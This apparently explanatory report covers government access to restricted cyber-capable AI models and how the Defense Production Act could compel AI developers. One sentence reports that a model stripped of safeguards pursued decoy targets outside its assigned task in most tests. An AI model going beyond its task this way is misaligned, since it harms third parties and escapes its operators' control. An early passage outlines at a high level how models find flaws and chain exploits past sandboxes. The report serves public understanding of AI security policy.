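# Government access to restricted cyber-capable AI models, and the Defense Production Act as a lever over AI companies

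## What a restricted cyber-capable model is, and what access to one can mean

A restricted AI model is a model, or a version of one, that its developer offers only to chosen users because of what it can do. Since April 2026, developers have held back several models because the models can find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations through a programme named Project Glasswing. In September, OpenAI, a rival American company, released its model GPT-6 Astra widely but kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Both are frontier models, the usual term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

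Governments also want these models, for conflicting purposes. One agency may want to test a model before its public release, another may want to use it to defend state networks or attack someone else's, and a third may want to keep it from a rival. The United States could also use an unusually strong legal tool, the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the President put national-defence orders ahead of other business.

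### From a flaw to an attack

A software flaw matters for security when someone can use an input to make the program do something its developers never intended. To find one, a model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model uses the output to write the next command. The model reads the program's code, looks for a place where a check may be missing, and runs an input that should trigger the error. Little is lost if the attempt fails, and the model tries again. A crash or data leak points to a possible flaw. The model then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine. A working exploit proves that the danger is real. Security researchers call a flaw that the program's maintainers don't yet know about a zero-day, because the maintainers have had no days to fix it.

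A single exploit seldom gets an attacker far because modern systems place several barriers in a row. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra got past more than one of them in expert-led tests. The model built a chain of exploits that started when a browser opened an HTML file, escaped the sandbox (which keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer) and ran commands on the machine itself. In a hardened operating system, which has extra protections, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to root, the account with full control. An attack on a whole network has further stages. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks for testing AI systems, covers finding what a network exposes to the outside, gaining a first foothold, surveying the machines inside and taking over several of them.

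Defenders and attackers do the same work until they have a working exploit. A maintainer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and an exploit helps show which of many reported bugs is most urgent. The defender then writes a patch, while the attacker keeps the flaw secret and uses the exploit. Because both send a model much the same requests, safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block certain uses) also stop legitimate work. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its checks could slow or halt legitimate tasks, including defensive security.

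A developer also cannot easily leave the skill out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models, sees the ability to attack networks as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A developer can still decide who uses the model and when. Timing matters because defenders who get a model first can close holes before attackers find them, although a patch protects only those who install it. Meanwhile, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though some of that rise may reflect better reporting.

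### What the British tests measured

Much of the public evidence on how far these models can get alone comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers can let an attack run without harming anyone. The best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, and the model must steal data from a protected internal database using reconnaissance, exploitation, stolen credentials, movement from machine to machine and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Each run had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

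Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved further on in its development) finished in 6 of 10. With only ten runs each, chance alone could explain the difference. But the later checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the improvement was probably real. According to the same report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave an earlier figure of 2 of 10.

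The Last Ones was an easy range in some respects. The model started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, and promised harder ranges.

AISI and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to build the hardest range so far, "Zero Energy", and the NCSC reviewed the design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on the machines. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The model started without login credentials and had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's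 chief administrator.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

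These scores could overstate or understate the models' abilities. A fault in the router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they started further in than AISI had planned. AISI had also turned off one family of Windows protections for technical reasons, and no human or AI team was responding to the intrusion. But Zorz notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could all have improved the scores, and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

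The main unknown is how well the models avoid detection. In June 2026 *AgentCyberRange* found that the frontier systems of the time tripped decoys and left warning signs under pressure from defenders. Zero Energy had no defenders on watch, so it cannot show whether newer models do better. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

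### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI grades its models under a document of its own, the Preparedness Framework, in which "Critical" is the cyber level above "High". A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions, which OpenAI set out in September:

- The model can find zero-day flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
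- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It confirmed the rating, its first at this level, on 1 September. The flagship GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter, cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol reached the same level in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In an internal test on recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra managed to run code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

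*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports tests of the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none in the top tier, "Elite". The Critical rating can still be correct, because OpenAI's conditions for it require success against hardened systems, not the best-defended ones in existence. The rating therefore does not mean that no system is safe from the model. Constantin reports that AISI's findings support the rating.

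The Critical label obliges OpenAI to have stronger safeguards during development and before release. With those in place, paying customers can use all three Critical models, though the version with looser cyber limits stays restricted. Anthropic, by contrast, restricted Mythos Preview as a whole, and some sceptics thought it was exaggerating the model's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records their point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Restriction thus depends partly on the model itself and partly on its developer's decision, which governments have tried to influence.

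### Six forms of access

"Access" can mean anything from a subscription to a copy of the model. The lowest level is ordinary use, and anything beyond it is privileged access. A ministry that subscribes gets the public version with its filters, under the developer's usage policy, which is the part of the contract that lists forbidden uses. The developer earns a fee and gives up nothing. The subscription may be of little use for security work, because OpenAI tightened the default limits on the GPT-6.2 models so much that, according to Infobae, they help less than GPT-6 Astra even with permitted cyber tasks.

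Early access gives a government time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before the 17 November date on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's published safety report on the model. A tester can use that time to warn the public, and a defender can use it to patch software. The developer, however, exposes an unfinished product and loses sales if it has to wait for a verdict. Organisations without access run the same vulnerable software but can't use the model to find its flaws. Those with access may also get upgrades. Anthropic gave its partners the stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. But any head start is short-lived. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the models that followed beat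 that trend.

With safeguards lowered, a user can use abilities that the public version blocks. AISI needed this for Zero Energy, because a tester who gets a refusal learns about the filter but little about the model's abilities. OpenAI planned to give defenders similar access through a programme named Daybreak Blue. Lower safeguards can also let a military or intelligence agency use the model as a weapon. The developer loses a main protection against misuse, including misuse by anyone who steals an account. The model may also go beyond its assigned task even when no user is malicious. When OpenAI set up decoy targets outside the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went after them in 56% of tests, though OpenAI reports that Astra never did.

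Reserved capacity is computing power that the developer sets aside for one customer. It is useful to a government that wants to examine the software of every power company and hospital in the country within a week, or that fears having to wait during a crisis. It makes little difference for a single job, given that the median Zero Energy run on GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The developer cannot sell reserved capacity to anyone else, so other customers wait longer or pay more.

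The weights are the numbers that training produces, and are in effect the model itself. A government with a copy could run the model on its own machines, including on a secret network, where the developer could not monitor it or switch it off. It could also retrain the model to remove refusals. No other form of access gives a government as much independence or requires the developer to give up as much, since the developer has to hand over its most valuable secret and trust another organisation to guard it. If a thief then copied the weights, nobody could undo the theft, and it would harm the public as well as the developer.

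A say over who else can use the model differs from other forms of access because it doesn't let the government do anything more with the model itself. It lets the government admit an ally, refuse a foreign bank or give its own utilities priority. The developer loses customers it would have chosen, but most of the harm falls on the organisations the government turns away, which may have no part in the discussion. The White House's dealings over customers under Executive Order 14409 concern this form of access.

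A government can have several of these kinds of access at once. AISI had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra and access with the model's safeguards off, but neither gave it a say over OpenAI's customers.

### How a government can get it

The government's options range from mild to severe. Officials can persuade a developer, which may agree because it wants expert testing, goodwill or protection from something worse. They can offer a contract that pays for the terms they want, which the developer is free to refuse. They can bar a supplier from agencies' systems and contracts, for instance through a supply-chain-risk designation, which makes refusal expensive. The US Commerce Department can require a developer to get an export licence before it serves foreign users, and it can impose this requirement on a single company through an "is-informed" letter. Finally, the government can order the company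 to supply, and the DPA is the statute American officials turn to for this.

The government's milder means often work because it also has severe ones, so a company's consent does not always show how free it was to refuse. Each of the 2026 cases therefore requires establishing what form of access the government sought, under which power, and who was left out as a result.

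## The Defense Production Act: what it lets a President order

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could supply the Korean War. Later administrations have used it for purposes ranging from missile production to baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress repealed four of the Act's seven original titles in 2009 (U.S. Code, 2023). Of the three that remain, Title I covers orders to companies, Title III covers funding for production, and Title VII contains definitions, the power to gather information and several other provisions. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

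"National defense" in the Act covers much more than the armed forces. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, it includes energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure, and help for a foreign country's military or infrastructure. Critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. A programme that used a restricted model to find flaws in the software of American power companies, or those of an ally, could therefore qualify.

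### Priority and allocation

Section 101(a) of the Act gives the President two powers. The priority power lets him require a company to perform a national-defence contract before any other and, to secure that priority, require any person he finds capable of the work to accept the contract. The allocation power lets him decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much they get and on what conditions, as far as he thinks the national defence requires. The priority power excludes employment contracts, so the President can use it to make an AI developer serve the army before other customers, but not to make the developer's engineers work for the government.

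Priority moves a buyer's order up the queue. Allocation doesn't require a purchase, so the government can use it to decide what happens to a whole supply, including the part it doesn't want to buy.

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, draws the line elsewhere in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. He considers the power to put government orders first well established, but compelled contracting and allocation largely untested. His division fits the practical stakes better, since a company that already sells to the government loses much less from an order than one that has refused to sell. But the statute ties compelled acceptance of orders to "the purpose of assuring such priority", so a company could argue that the government may force a sale only to get priority for something already on offer.

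Section 101(b) limits both powers. It dates from the last weeks of the Korean War, when Congress kept the controls for defence production and withdrew most of them from the civilian market. The President may not control the general distribution of a material in that market unless he makes two findings:

- The material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence.
- The government has no other way to meet defence needs for it without dislocating normal civilian distribution so badly as to cause appreciable hardship.

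The statute requires these findings only when the government controls general distribution, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats them as a condition on any use of Title I. An agency that only wants its own order filled first needs neither finding. President Trump made both findings in March 2020, in Executive Order 13909, for "health and medical resources" needed against COVID-19, including ventilators and protective equipment. He then let the Health Secretary control how those goods were distributed among civilians and add other goods to the list.

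The Commerce Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations make allocation a last resort. Commerce may allocate only when priority orders can't secure enough supply for defence or would cause a severe and prolonged disruption of the civilian economy. It must first write a plan that includes the quantities, the start and end dates and the effect on the civilian market. To control a material's general distribution, the Secretary of Commerce must also put the two findings in writing, and the President must approve them.

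An allocation order can take three forms, each with a plausible counterpart in AI. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, which for an AI developer would mean keeping computing power idle. A directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it, such as diverting a service from one purpose to another. An allotment limits the quantity that may go to a specified use. The company must comply with any of these as far as it can, and it has no list of permitted grounds for refusal like the one suppliers have for priority orders.

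Commerce has to spread allocation orders equitably among suppliers and may not make any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. This safeguard works for copper, which many firms produce, but it would work badly for a restricted model, because if only one developer has the model the government wants, no other supplier can share the burden.

The US government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, whom Rozenshtein cites.

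### How a rated order works

The President has divided the Title I powers among six departments. Agriculture covers food, for example, and Health and Human Services covers medical supplies. Commerce covers all materials, services and facilities not assigned to another department, so AI models would most naturally fall to it. Commerce's rules are called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) made the latest substantial revision.

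1. The Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security determines in writing that a programme is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence.
2. An agency places an order for that programme. Commerce has authorised five agencies to do this: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government.
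3. The agency marks the order with a rating. This consists of the letters DO or DX, which give the level of priority, and a symbol for the programme, such as A7 for defence electronics and communications. The order also needs a signature, a statement that it is a rated order, and a delivery date. "Immediately" doesn't count as a date.
4. The supplier accepts or rejects the order in writing, within 15 working days for a DO rating and 10 for a DX. In an emergency the agency can cut this to 12 hours, or to 6 if the hazard has already struck.
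5. A supplier that accepts must schedule its work to meet the date and must place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs. A firm with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system buys the semiconductors under the same DO-A3 rating.

A DX order goes ahead of a DO order, and both go ahead of unrated ones. When two orders of the same rank conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date comes first. Commerce can also issue a directive that overrides all of them.

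Rated orders are routine. The *DPA Title I One Pager for Industry* from NDIA, a trade association of defence contractors, explains that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts carry a DO rating, while very few programmes qualify for DX. A company can work under rated orders for years without any official threatening it.

A rating only gets the government faster delivery. Under the priorities rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the supplier may not charge more for a rated order or impose different terms than it would for a comparable unrated one. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in 2024 that suppliers also need not cut their prices or give rated orders more favourable terms. The buyer may not use a rating to get more than it needs, or sooner than it needs it. Without special authority, a supplier can't use a rating to buy equipment for expanding its plant, so a developer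 with a rated order for model access couldn't use it to get equipment for a new data centre ahead of other buyers.

### When a supplier can refuse

A supplier must generally accept rated orders. If it can't meet the requested delivery date, or if meeting it would interfere with rated orders of the same or higher rank that it has already accepted, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It can't reject a date because of a conflict with ordinary customers' orders.

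Apart from timing, the supplier may refuse an order in five cases, as long as it doesn't discriminate among customers:

- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The supplier doesn't supply the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. This ground doesn't work against the US government.
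- Accepting the order would breach another rule or order that Commerce has issued under the Act or related statutes.

The list does not include danger, so a developer that thinks a use of its model is too risky has to fit its objection under one of the listed grounds. The first two are the most promising.

A developer could argue that its usage policy is a regularly established term of sale. If every customer has to accept a ban on attacking other people's networks and an agency won't, the developer can point to the ban and refuse. But a restricted model may have only a few dozen users, each with a negotiated contract, and the developer may have given one of them a version with the safeguards off, as OpenAI did for AISI's tests. An agency could reply that such a developer has no regular terms, or that it is discriminating among customers. It could also argue that "terms of sale or payment"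 means price, credit and delivery, not what the buyer does with the product afterwards. Commerce wrote the rule with industrial goods in mind, and either reading seems defensible.

The second ground depends on how the product is defined. A developer that already serves selected partners can hardly claim that it doesn't supply the model. It has a better case if the agency wants something no customer gets, such as a version without filters or a copy of the weights. Whether the government could use the Act to remove safeguards became the central legal question in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026.

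According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security hold that the Act lets them make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, because Congress would have had to state so large a power clearly. The statute gives the agencies some support, because it refers to any person the President finds "capable" of performance, and a company can be capable of making something it has never sold. The Agriculture Department's version of the rule is closer to the agencies' view than Commerce's is. It lets a food supplier refuse a service "not capable of being performed", while Commerce's version says "not performed", which gives suppliers more room to refuse.

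The own-use ground could protect a model that a developer runs only inside the company. It weakens once the developer sells access, even to a few trusted partners. The developer must then accept rated orders up to the quantity it has sold over the past two years, or up to the share of its production that it sold in that period, whichever is greater. A developer that keeps a model entirely to itself therefore has a clearer right to refuse than one that lets a few hospitals and banks use it to defend themselves.

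All five grounds for refusal apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department can remove one in a particular case, though it can't exceed its powers under the statute. A supplier may ask for an adjustment or exception, and may appeal, but both requests go first to Commerce. A company that wants an independent decision has to go to court.

### A developer with 100 units

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing capacity for a restricted model in March and has promised 90 of them to ordinary customers. An agency then places a DO order for 30 units that month to check power companies' software. The developer must give the agency the 10 spare units and take the other 20 from customers, who keep 70 of their 90.

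The regulation doesn't rank unrated orders, so the developer chooses which customers to cut. It could cut everyone by about 22%, or drop one customer with 20 units and leave the rest alone. That customer could be an advertising agency or a hospital using the model to patch its own network. The developer might avoid the cut if some customers can wait until April, since it has to rearrange its schedule only when it can't otherwise meet the agency's date. It has less flexibility than a steel mill, because it can't store February's unused computing hours for March.

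The result changes if some of the existing customers also hold rated orders.

| Promises for March | New order for 30 units | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 90 units unrated | DO | The new buyer gets 30. Unrated customers drop from 90 to 70. |
| 80 units DO, 10 unrated | DO | Only 20 units are free of rated claims. The developer must refuse the date and offer the earliest one it can meet. |
| 80 units DO, 10 unrated | DX | The new buyer gets 30. The earlier DO buyers drop from 80 to 70, and unrated customers from 10 to 0. |

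The loss can also fall on another company's customers. If the developer rents its computing power, it could place a rated order for 20 more units with the cloud company that owns the machines. The developer's customers would then keep their 90 units, but the cloud company would have to take the 20 from its other customers, who may have no connection to the model.

The order leaves several matters open:

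- Who uses the remaining 70 units is still up to the developer. The agency has gained capacity, with no say over other customers.
- The agency gets the model on comparable terms, filters and usage policy included, unless it can win the argument over terms of sale or Commerce removes that ground for refusal.
- The price should match that of a comparable unrated order, but a restricted model may not have one.
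- Whether the agency really needs 30 units is hard for the developer to check, although the regulation bars it from ordering more than it needs.

To decide who gets the other 70 units, the government would have to use allocation or find a way to give ratings to the customers it favours.

### Fines, lawsuits, information and money

Under section 103, *Penalties* in the U.S. Code, anyone who wilfully breaks a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a judge for an injunction under FEMA's rules for the Act (*Violations, penalties, and remedies* in the Code of Federal Regulations), and a company that defies an injunction risks contempt of court. According to Rozenshtein, Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, said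 a company would more likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days.

Under section 707, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result directly or indirectly from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In the example, the customers who lost 20 units couldn't win damages from the developer for a shortfall that the rated order caused. This protection makes it easier for a company to obey, and may even make a formal order more attractive than a quiet request, because a developer that cuts off a customer after a telephone call from an official has no order to cite in its defense.

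Section 705 lets the President demand reports, inspect books and premises, issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony where necessary to administer the Act, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The power lasts for two years after the Act lapses. It also covers studies of what American industry can supply for national defence, which makes it useful well before any shortage. The Biden administration relied on it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their models. An official drafting an allocation plan would need to know how much capacity a developer has and whom it serves, and could use Section 705 to find out.

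Section 708 lets competing companies make voluntary agreements with the government's approval, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. In March 2020 President Trump delegated his power under section 708 so that businesses could cooperate in producing and distributing medical supplies. Rival AI developers might use such an agreement to decide together which hospitals or utilities should get their models first. Without the antitrust defence, that decision could look like collusion. The Congressional Research Service notes that sections 707 and 708 continue even when the rest of the Act expires.

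Title III provides financial support for production. The government can guarantee loans under section 301, make loans under section 302, and use section 303 to buy goods in advance, promise to buy them or subsidise their production. It can also install equipment in private factories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. Canadian, British and Australian businesses can also qualify for some of this help. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for activities under the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027. Section 303 aid of more than $50 million for a single industrial shortfall normally requires an act of Congress, a limit that does not apply to rated orders.

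In the example, Title III could pay for 30 extra units without taking anything from any customer. But a new data centre takes time to build, so it wouldn't help an agency that needs to check power companies' software in March. Funding also doesn't make a developer accept a customer that it has decided to exclude.

### What Presidents have used it for

In January 2001 California's electricity crisis left Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the state's main utilities, close to bankruptcy, and gas suppliers feared it wouldn't pay them. On his last full day in office, President Clinton used the Act together with natural-gas legislation to make them keep selling to the company, and President George W. Bush extended the orders into February. The orders took away the suppliers' right to refuse a risky customer but didn't require them to produce anything new, since they already had the gas and sold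 it every day. Commerce's rules let a supplier refuse a buyer who can't meet its payment terms, but energy falls under a different department and has its own clause in section 101(c).

The ventilator orders of 2020 went further. In March, President Trump directed the Health Secretary to make General Motors accept ventilator contracts and put them ahead of other orders. The resulting contract was for 30,000 machines. The order is limited evidence that the Act can compel a company to make a new kind of product, because the car maker had already begun preparing production with Ventec, a ventilator company, and never challenged the order in court.

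A President can also use the Act to give private companies' orders priority over those of other buyers. During the infant formula shortage of 2022, President Biden invoked it to prioritize formula manufacturers' orders for ingredients and equipment. Abbott, one of the largest producers, gained priority for supplies such as sugar and corn syrup. The government did not buy these supplies itself.

That precedent may matter most for restricted models. Commerce's rules also let the department authorise a private firm to place rated orders. If Homeland Security determined that protecting hospital networks was a national-defence programme, Commerce could in principle let chosen hospitals place rated orders for access to a model. Each order would move other customers back in the queue, so officials would gain considerable influence over who got access without issuing an allocation order. They still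 couldn't ban a customer outright, and the developer could invoke its grounds for refusal.

In all three episodes the goods were familiar, and nobody claimed they were too dangerous to supply. A developer restricts a model because it fears what some users would do with it, and none of these cases tested that kind of objection.

### Is access to a model a "material" or a "service"?

The Act's definitions don't mention software or AI, but they are broad enough that this probably matters little for a simple priority order. "Services" include any effort needed for, or incidental to, the development, delivery or use of an industrial resource or a "critical technology item", and any effort needed for other national-defence programmes. Running a model on the developer's own machines to answer an agency's requests fits that description well. Rozenshtein reports that the government regularly uses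 priority ratings for software and IT services, and he thinks the 2023 reporting duty makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all.

Other terms in the Act might also cover AI models and the computers that run them. "Materials" include products, items of supply, and technical information ancillary to their use, so a copy of a model's weights might count as a material even if access to the model over the internet doesn't. "Facilities" include buildings and services relating to their use, which could cover computing capacity in a data centre. The President can also designate any technology essential to the national defence as "critical".

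Whether access to a model is a material or a service matters much more for allocation. Section 101(a) covers materials, services and facilities, but section 101(b) requires the President to make two findings only before controlling the general distribution of a "material" in the civilian market. This gap seems to exist because Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991 but left section 101(b) unchanged. If access to a model is a service, a government lawyer could argue that the President may decide who in the civilian market gets it without finding that it is scarce or that defence needs cannot be met another way.

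A company could respond by describing the model as a product and access to it as an ancillary service, since the definition of materials includes services ancillary to a product's use. Commerce's rules also restrict the allocation of services as well as materials, and they bind the department until it changes them. The company could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein thinks that argument gets stronger the further a demand moves from priority access to an existing product. But he also thinks the allocation clause's broad wording, including "upon such conditions", arguably favours the government when it wants an existing model on different terms.

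## The 2023 order that made AI developers report under the Act

President Biden used the Defense Production Act on AI developers more than two years before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but only to demand information. His Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 covered AI policy across the federal government. Section 4.2(a) relied on the Act and gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to develop one.

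*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was a model that could automatically find and exploit software flaws in a wide range of targets. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards. The definition would fit the models that developers began to restrict in 2026.

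Companies had to report on:

- Training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers.
- Who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them.
- The results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response. Until the government published testing guidance, this included any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, exploit software flaws, influence real events or copy itself.

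Anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

Commerce could refine the technical conditions later. Until then, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication), or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The duty also applied to a computing cluster if it sat in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in just under 12 days, though real training runs are less efficient and would take longer.

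The general threshold was slightly above the computing power used for GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, according to a congressional estimate cited in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, objected that a model below any such threshold could still be dangerous. Computing power is easy to count before training starts, but it only roughly predicts what the finished model can do. The 2026 order on frontier models uses a test of cyber capability instead.

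### Why the White House chose section 705

Congress had passed no AI law that required these reports, but Section 705 of the Act already let the government gather information about industry. An earlier executive order had delegated that power to Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security regularly used it to survey industries that matter to defence and had standing approval for the paperwork. With only 90 days available, sending a questionnaire under an existing programme was much easier than building a new one.

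The President could also use this power without declaring an emergency or finding that anything was scarce. The same order sought reports from cloud companies on foreign customers who trained large models, but for that part Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. That law is aimed at foreign threats, so it would have been a poor fit for American companies training their own models.

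Section 705 lets the government require companies to provide information, but it doesn't let officials order a company to deliver a model, lower its safeguards or postpone its release. A developer could report that its model wrote working exploits and then put the model on sale the next day. To stop the sale, officials would need another power or the company's agreement.

The inspection power extends to "property", so a government lawyer might argue that it covers the model itself, because a model is property and running it is a form of inspection. Commerce never proposed this. Its officials could still use developers' answers, because learning about a model months before release would give them time to ask for early access or prepare a rated order.

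### The first requests, January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford that companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. This overstated the duty, which applied only above the threshold. She didn't say what the government would do with the information.

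Three days later the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that agencies had used the Act to "compel" the reports. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, described a more ambitious purpose in Boak's *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024). He said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before they were released to the public, and that companies had to "meet that bar". But section 705 gave Commerce no means of enforcing a bar, and the tests had no common standard yet, so two companies could report good results after testing quite different things.

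Some outside experts thought the reporting requirement was modest. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, said it was reasonable for the government to know what developers were doing, given the billions they were spending. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, welcomed the reports but wanted much more oversight.

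### The charge of overreach

Opponents argued that Biden had used a production law to regulate AI generally. In February 2024 the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to Raimondo. According to the Utah Attorney General, who signed the letter, they argued that the Act lets a President order materials for military defence but not supervise the development of a new technology.

A House subcommittee took up the dispute in March, as recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Nancy Mace, the Republican chairwoman, asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" and called the use of the Act apparently illegal. She said the Act was for war or emergency, and a power justified by AI would have no natural end because AI isn't going away.

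Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies, made the fullest legal case against the order. He argued that the Act exists to deal with threats to American industry's ability to supply what defence needs, and that there was no such threat because the United States led the world in AI. He also said that reporting wouldn't increase the supply of AI. His most fundamental objection was that a President can't use the Act to get ahead of Congress, which was then considering 28 AI bills. He warned that the order had no limiting principle, so a later President could demand similar secrets from companies in any new field.

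Critics also warned that a government file showing where the largest clusters are and how developers protect their weights would be valuable to a foreign spy. Mace pointed out that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, overstated the order's demands when she told the subcommittee that developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming. Section 4.2(a) required them only to report red-teaming results.

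At the hearing, the order's defenders mostly argued that it was needed rather than that the Act authorized it. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, said that Congress had failed to act and the President had to fill the gap. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution likewise said that Biden had turned to the Act because Congress had set no rules. Congress's inaction may explain why he wanted to use the Act, but it doesn't give a President legal authority he otherwise lacks.

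### Commerce's proposed rule and its defence

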